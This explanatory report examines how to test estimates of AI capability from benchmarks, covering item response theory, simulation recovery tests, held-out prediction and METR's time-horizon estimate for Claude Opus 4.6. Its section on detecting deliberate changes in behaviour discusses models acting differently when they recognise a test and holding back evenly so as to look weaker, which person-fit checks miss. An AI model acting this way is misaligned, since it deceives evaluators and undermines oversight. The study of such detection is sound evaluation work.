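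Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the physics of materials, avoids this problem because experts checked every question, regardless of how the models had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, Fable 5's from 53.5% to 85.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.5% to 78.1%. Repairs involve judgment, and a clearer question may also be easier. Even so, this is better evidence than the HLE result that faulty questions had hidden much of what the models could do.

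An evaluator who can't check every question can check random samples of both the passes and the failures to estimate how many of each were scored wrongly.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

Developers also decide which results to publish. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks vary around its overall capability with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. If its developer publishes only the best five, their average is about 0.22 logits too high.

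Ho and colleagues used their Rosetta Stone method to look for this effect, and for models that developers had trained to do well on particular benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published its own model's score on it. The test had four steps:

1. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because those that developers ignore tend to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with ten others.
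2. Estimate every model's capability twice, once from each group. One benchmark has to be in both groups to put the two estimates on the same scale, so they repeated the analysis with different benchmarks in that role.
3. Average the differences between the two estimates.
4. Divide the benchmarks into two groups at random many times, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had optimized for. At a rate of 0.55 units a year, that is between two and three months of progress. Random groupings of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the result is not statistically significant.

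This is some evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one, because there are few benchmarks and the definition of "optimized-for" is loose. A benchmark counts as optimized-for in the analysis of every model, even if only one developer ever published a score on it. A sharper test would check whether each developer's models do unusually well on the benchmarks it publishes scores on.

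The test also could not detect one kind of optimisation, however many benchmarks were included. If every developer's training raised scores on the optimised-for benchmarks by the same number of logits, the software would estimate that those benchmarks were easier and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged. Comparisons between the models would be unaffected, but the scores could mislead someone who used them to predict success on unfamiliar work, because the models would do worse there than on the benchmarks they had trained for.

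Ho and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping some at random, and 95% of the resulting estimates of yearly progress fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units. This suggests that accidental gaps in the data have a limited effect, but people do not choose benchmarks at random. The people who compiled the collection gave priority to benchmarks that models have not yet saturated, and developers choose which scores to announce. A developer could remove its own part of the problem by naming the benchmarks before testing a model and then publishing every result.

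## Testing whether an estimate is right

Evaluators can't observe a system's true capability, so they have to test estimates of it indirectly. For example, they can try the method on simulated data for which they know the answer, or predict results they have not yet seen. An estimate can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Recovering known values from simulated data

In a recovery test, an analyst invents capabilities and difficulties, uses them to generate a table of successes and failures, and fits a statistical model to the table. If the model's estimates are far from the invented values, its estimates from a real table of the same size will probably be no more accurate.

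Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran such tests under 18,000 conditions. Evaluators use software designed for exams, but a benchmark usually has many more questions than an exam and far fewer test-takers. The capabilities of AI models may also be skewed or clustered rather than bell-shaped. To make the invented data realistic, Jiang and colleagues took question properties and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They generated results under three common IRT models and compared four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible sets of values at random), variational inference (a faster approximation) and a neural network.

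The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle them sometimes produced unreliable model rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or when capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Item response theory (IRT) models generated all the data, so these errors can occur even when IRT describes the systems correctly.

The number of systems strongly affects how precisely a question's difficulty can be estimated. If every system's capability is known, every slope is 1, and only one question's difficulty is unknown, the standard error of that difficulty is 1/√(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of systems and p is their chance of success on the question.

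| Systems | Standard error if the systems are at the question's level | If they are all three logits below it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Adding more questions does not reduce these errors, because each new question has its own unknown difficulty. If 30 systems each have an ability three logits below a question's difficulty, there is a 23% chance that none of them solves it, and the question then has no finite difficulty estimate.

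Tools that assume a normal distribution of capability work poorly when models form clusters. Suppose 25 older models have a capability of −1 and five newer ones have a capability of 3. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put about a third of the models between 0 and 2, where there are none. Marginal maximum likelihood using this distribution would average over capabilities that no model has, which can distort the estimated difficulties and slopes.

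Jiang and colleagues require an adequate sample size and diagnostic checks before trusting the results. An evaluator can check whether a table is large enough by simulating tables with the same number of systems, the same questions and a similar spread of capabilities.

Slope estimates can be tested on real data by comparing them across two groups of models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* randomly divided a set of AI models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. The researchers picked the 25 questions with the highest slopes in one half and looked up their slopes in the other. On two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, these questions kept only 28% and 38% of their original slope on average. Many of the original slopes were high by chance, since the highest of hundreds of noisy estimates are usually too high. When the researchers added a penalty on extreme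 values, the questions kept 68% and 76%. Without such a check, an evaluator who builds a short test from the highest-slope questions may be choosing questions whose slopes were high only by chance.

Analysts can also test the standard errors. Takayama and Shimizu generated 100 datasets for each condition in their simulations and compared the standard errors from their formulas with how much the estimates varied across those datasets. But they drew all the responses independently, so the test could not show how inaccurate the formulas are when several models are versions of one another.

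### What a recovery test takes for granted

If an analyst generates data from a model and then fits the same model, closely recovering the values used to generate the data shows that the software works and the table is large enough, but not that real AI systems behave like the model. Takayama and Shimizu's central assumption is that answer probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have the same average. They state that their simulations impose this assumption and don't establish it for any real benchmark.

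For example, in the earlier comparison of two systems, lucky guesses on hard multiple-choice questions made a true gap of 1 logit look like 0.11 logits. A simulation without guessing would recover the gap almost perfectly, so it would not reveal this error.

A more demanding test generates data from several models and checks how well each method does when its assumptions are wrong. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) does this for school exams, using five models, including one that allows for guessing. It measures the errors in estimates of ability and of the curves that link ability to success. Each dataset had 4,096 students and 128 questions, with question properties taken from the PISA school surveys. Anyone adapting this design to AI evaluation would need to simulate far fewer test-takers, because a method that tolerates wrong assumptions with 4,096 students may not do so with 40 AI systems.

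Even this test covers only the mistakes the analyst thought to include. To find out whether a model describes real systems, the analyst has to use it to predict their results.

### Predicting results that the analyst left out

The usual way to test an estimate is to hide some results, fit the statistical model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the hidden results. The strength of this test depends on which results the analyst hides.

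| Hidden results | What good predictions support | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells of the table | Filling gaps for known systems and tasks | Repeated attempts or similar tasks may give the answer away |
| Whole tasks | Predicting success on new tasks of a familiar kind | Near-copies of those tasks may remain in the data |
| Whole families of similar tasks | Predicting success on less familiar tasks | Work outside the test suite may be different |
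| Whole systems | Placing a new system from a few results | A close relative of the new system may remain in the data |
| All systems released after some date | Measuring future systems | The next change in training methods may have other effects |

Suppose a system always succeeds on half the task families and always fails on the other half, and success is unrelated to task length. A method that looks at similar tasks will predict every result correctly if the analyst hides one task at a time, but can do no better than chance if the analyst hides whole families. Ndzomga's study of agent benchmarks found a similar but smaller drop in accuracy when the data included no other system with the same scaffold.

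Item response theory (IRT) alone cannot predict success on a task that no system has attempted, but it can estimate the ability of a held-out system if the analyst first reveals a few of that system's results.

Hiding later releases most closely imitates how evaluators use a scale, since they want to measure next year's models with this year's difficulty estimates. A random split is easier to pass because both parts contain models from every period. Meng and colleagues' analysis of LiveCodeBench came close to a test by date. In it, newer models did better on hard problems than their results on easier ones implied, at least if slopes were equal.

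Predictions can also test differences that a plain average doesn't show. *Position* (2025) notes that two models with the same accuracy can receive different IRT estimates if their errors fall on questions with different slopes. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions with a slope of 2 and 50 with a slope of 0.5. One model solves 30 of the steeper questions and 20 of the others, while a second solves 20 of the steeper questions and 30 of the others. Both score 50%, but the first gets the higher estimate. If that difference is real, the first model should do better on new questions of the same kinds. If the two do equally well, the slopes were probably noise.

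### METR's test on task families

METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting its time-horizon curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one model and one family, and remove all of that model's attempts at tasks in the family.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining results.
3. Predict the model's success rate on each of the removed tasks.
4. Repeat this for every model and every family, and combine the errors.

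METR left out whole families of tasks rather than single tasks because tasks in one family can be very similar. It scored each curve by its squared errors and by the probability the curve gave to the actual results.

The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best on both measures. A separate slope for each model can fit that model's own results more closely, but METR suggests that the noise from estimating it outweighs this benefit. Predictions improved steadily as METR pulled the separate slopes towards their average. This doesn't prove that every AI system has the same slope, because with about 230 tasks, a slightly wrong common slope can predict better than a noisy estimate of each system's own slope.

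Most of the other logistic curves and two methods with differently shaped curves did nearly as well. Yet using the common slope shortens Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 8 hours 20 minutes. The next table shows how two curves can predict similar results but give different horizons. The slope of 0.84 fits METR's 50% and 80% horizons for the common-slope version.

| Task length in human time | Slope 0.6, horizon 12 hours | Slope 0.84, horizon 8 hours 20 minutes |
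|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 42% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The predictions differ by no more than about four percentage points for tasks of up to four hours, which make up most of METR's suite, and by about eight points at 12 hours. Distinguishing 50% from 42% would take about 170 independent tasks of that length, and METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A test that averages the errors over all tasks is therefore little help in determining which horizon is right.

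Testing the AI system on additional long tasks would settle that disagreement, but it wouldn't help us choose between scales that give identical predictions, such as θ and e^θ in the Rasch model.

### Agreement with other measures

If two measures built in different ways put AI systems in similar positions, it is less likely that either is an accident of its method. Ho and colleagues compared their Rosetta Stone capabilities, which come from benchmark scores, with METR's time horizons. They randomly chose about 60% of the models with both measures, fitted a straight line between capability C and the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the remaining 40%. The line explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85):

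horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An increase of about 0.19 in capability therefore doubles the predicted horizon. The formula gives 37 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a capability of 2.22, while METR's original estimate was 59 minutes.

Individual benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but Ho and colleagues give this little weight because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon.

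General progress over time could by itself produce an R² of 0.85, just as it can produce high correlations between benchmarks, so the fit is not necessarily strong evidence. Splitting the models at random doesn't prevent this, because both parts contain old and new models. A better test would compare models released within a few months of each other and check whether those with unusually high benchmark capability also have unusually long horizons.

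Task selection could also contribute to the agreement. METR's suite consists mostly of software work, and the benchmarks include several on programming and mathematics. Test builders prefer tasks with clear answers, and developers may train their models heavily on them. Both measures could then rise together while performance on work with less clear answers improves more slowly. METR's much shorter horizons for using a computer by sight suggest that the agreement may not extend far beyond these tasks.

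Shared subject matter is probably not the whole explanation. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software issues and resembles METR's tasks more than most benchmarks do. Yet Ho and colleagues found that it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, likely in part because fewer models had scores on it. Zhou and colleagues explain that tests correlate when their difficulties vary enough to make test-takers' scores vary. A scale that combines many benchmarks covers a wider range of models, which alone can raise R².

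Agreement between two indexes is weaker evidence if they use some of the same benchmarks. Suppose each index averages ten benchmarks and the two have five in common. Among models with equal capability, whose scores differ only by chance, the two indexes would still correlate at 0.5. An analyst can remove the shared benchmarks and compare the indexes again.

A high correlation between two indexes across all models also reveals little about how the top models compare. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, cites inconsistent leaderboards and poor separation among the top models as reasons to doubt benchmark results. Two indexes can agree almost perfectly that 2026 models are better than 2023 models but disagree about which current model is best. They can even rank all the models in the same order but space them differently. Zhu's two scales did this and gave very different results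 for AI prices.

### People on the Rosetta Stone scale

Another check is to estimate the capability of groups whose order is already clear. Experts should score higher than average people on a scale of general capability. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research organisation, collected published human scores on the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used and added each group of people to the data as if it were an AI model.

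With all 38 benchmarks, the check failed. Average people came out above both domain experts and skilled generalists. The Lab then removed eight benchmarks on which the order of difficulty for people was too different from the order for AI systems, mostly tests of common sense. On the remaining 30, the groups fell into the expected order:

| Group of people | Capability on this scale | When the best AI models passed it |
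|---|---|---|
| Top performers | 4.53 | Not in the Lab's data |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not in the Lab's data |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |

Domain experts have the same capability as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on this scale. One reader objected that models cannot have surpassed average people and skilled generalists, since both are still employable. The Lab replied that the result covers only technical and scientific benchmark questions, not whole jobs.

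The expected order is weak evidence for the scale, because the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed the benchmarks that conflicted with it. A different set of benchmarks, chosen before looking at the results, would be a fairer test.

The failure with all 38 benchmarks is not conclusive either, because the wrong order of the human groups came at least partly from which tests each group had taken. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but count as difficult here because AI results set the scale. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. When the Lab added rough guesses for the missing scores, most expert groups moved back above average people, although the estimate for average people was still too high.

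Each group's estimate also depends on very few results, usually two to four. The top performers' estimate of 4.53 comes from a leading player of a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who each scored 90%. The medallist's score was on the whole MATH benchmark, but the Lab entered it as a score on level 5, the hardest, which probably makes the estimate too high. Skilled generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The formula doesn't allow for guessing, so that score still counts as evidence of some ability.

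### Checking one system's pattern of answers

The tests so far concern a whole scale. An estimate for one system can still be wrong if that system's answers do not fit the scale. Two systems with the same score may have very different patterns of success:

| Result on two easy and two hard questions | Probability under the Rasch model |
|---|---|
| Solves both easy ones, fails both hard ones | 60% |
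| Fails both easy ones, solves both hard ones | 0.02% |

Suppose a test has two easy questions, each two logits below a system's capability, and two hard ones, each two logits above it. Getting only the easy questions right and getting only the hard ones right both give a score of 50% and the same capability estimate, but the second pattern is about 3,000 times less likely. *Person-fit* statistics measure how improbable a pattern of answers is at the estimated capability. In exams, a poor fit can reveal cheating or careless answers.

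Person-fit checks need results on individual questions, which many developers do not publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them, partly because evaluators can then check whether scores reflect the intended capability or other factors, such as answer format and contamination.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in August 2026, applies these ideas to safety. The researchers gave 192 chat models about 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks. In their two-parameter model, θ measures how readily a chat model gives the response that a benchmark counts as safe or truthful, which is a tendency rather than a capability.

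Three dimensions explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 47% for one dimension:

- Refusal strictness, on which models that refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones.
- Truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm, which involves the benchmarks AdvBench and Health-ORSC and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

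A single average safety score hides the trade-off in the first of these, because a model can raise its score on several benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind. The researchers say they can't clearly decide between two and three dimensions, though one version of their test favoured two.

The study also checked whether short tests could replace the full benchmarks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers selected questions using three quarters of the models and tried those questions on the remaining models. They built a fixed 25-question test for each dimension.

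| Dimension | Error with selected questions | Error with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 |

Selecting questions helped noticeably with the first two dimensions but hardly at all with contextual harm. With adaptive selection, about ten questions were enough to estimate the scores on three of the benchmarks fairly well. By 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The trials show that a short test can reproduce the results of a long one for models like those in the sample. The researchers caution that the trials do not show that the long test predicts safety in actual use, and that future models will need a new calibration.

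### Detecting deliberate changes in behaviour

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* imitated this by instructing ordinary models to act more cautiously than usual, either throughout a test or in only parts of it. It set the person-fit alarm at a threshold that would also flag 10% of unaltered models.

When the instructed change affected only part of the test, person-fit detected 90% to 97% of the runs. When it affected the whole test, person-fit detected only 35%, because a model that is equally cautious on every question looks like an ordinary model with a different θ. A second check, which compares a model's θ with an earlier estimate for the same model, detected 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks detected at least 94% of the runs of each type.

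If a model holds back equally on every task in a capability test, its results match those of a weaker model, and no statistic calculated from those results alone can distinguish the two models. Comparing the results with an earlier estimate helps when a model has been on sale for months, but a new model has no earlier estimate.

The alarm can also flag honest models. If 5 of 100 models hid their usual behaviour in part of a test, the alarm would flag four or five of them and about ten honest models, so only about a third of the flagged models would be hiding anything. A specialised model could also have an odd pattern of results, for example if it reads diagrams far better than other models of similar capability.

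A related check compares new answers with earlier ones to see whether a company still runs the same model under the same name. This matters for any response matrix because a row that mixes results from two models doesn't accurately describe either one. Researchers collected new answers to 500 questions from each of 16 online services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They warn that matching answers show that the behaviour has stayed the same, but not that the underlying model is identical.

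In the tests of deliberate changes, the altered models only followed a simple instruction. The researchers expect specially trained models to be harder to catch, so the detection rates probably overstate how often a model that tries to avoid detection would be caught.

### Systems whose capability is known

Testers can check a method on a system whose capability they know from how it works, such as a program that solves every maze up to 20 by 20 and fails every larger one. Any sound method should place the program's capability at that size, whichever mazes the test contains. This is a better test than simulated data because a real program produces the results. But the program has a sharp cutoff, while language models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones.

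A tester can also weaken a real model by a known amount, for instance by replacing a random 20% of its answers with wrong ones. If the model originally succeeded on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, its success rates would fall to 72% and 24%, which are drops of 1.25 and 0.31 logits. The tester knows that the weakened model is worse and knows its exact success rates, but because the drop in logits varies with difficulty, the two versions have no single correct distance between them in the Rasch model. This test can therefore check the order of the estimates, but not their spacing.

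One way to test an estimate is to check that it doesn't fall when a system's results improve. In METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, changing the results on the shortest tasks to perfect scores lowered the estimated 50% horizon. This could not happen with a slope fixed in advance, because the estimate would depend only on the weighted number of successes. The common slope therefore has this advantage in addition to its better predictions.

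Researchers can also have language models imitate students of a chosen ability. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models prompted to do this cluster in a narrow band of ability, partly because developers train them to give correct answers. They can still distinguish easier questions from harder ones within that band. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) instead uses additional training to make a version of Qwen3.5 answer like students of different abilities. In both cases, "weak student" describes the ability researchers asked for, so they still need real students' results to check whether the model performs at that level.

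When a method is tested on systems whose capability is known, its failures are more informative than its successes about how it will perform on ordinary models. If it misestimates a known capability, there is little reason to trust it on other systems. If it succeeds, it may still fail on ordinary models, whose weaknesses were not designed and may have many causes at once.

### A checklist applied to one estimate

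METR's March 2026 estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes is published in enough detail to apply these checks.

1. *Define the quantity.* The estimate is the length of task, in the time of METR's skilled workers, at which the model succeeds half the time with METR's scaffold and scoring rules.
2. *Check that the tasks reach the estimated level.* They barely do. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and most of the lengths above eight hours were estimates.
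3. *Simulate the known sources of error.* METR's correction for random errors in task lengths reduces the horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, with a wide margin of uncertainty.
4. *Predict unseen results.* The curve does about as well as most alternatives. The common slope does better and gives 8 hours 20 minutes.
5. *Change the tasks.* With only the private tasks, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in length as well lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes.
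6. *Look for unusual results.* The model did far better than Claude Opus 4.5 on the public AI research tasks. On two of them, the success rate rose from 25% to 86% and from 25% to 100%. A few tasks can therefore move the estimate a long way.
7. *Compare an outside measure.* Under the formula of Ho and colleagues, the difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 38 minutes is only about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The published interval for o1-mini is five points wide, so the index is too imprecise to choose between the two horizons.
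8. *Test a system of known order.* The estimate fails, because better results on short tasks lower it.

The checks favour a horizon below 12 hours. An evaluator could reasonably report a range of about 5 to 12 hours for tasks like METR's, and add that the choice of tasks often shifts the estimate by a further factor of two in either direction.
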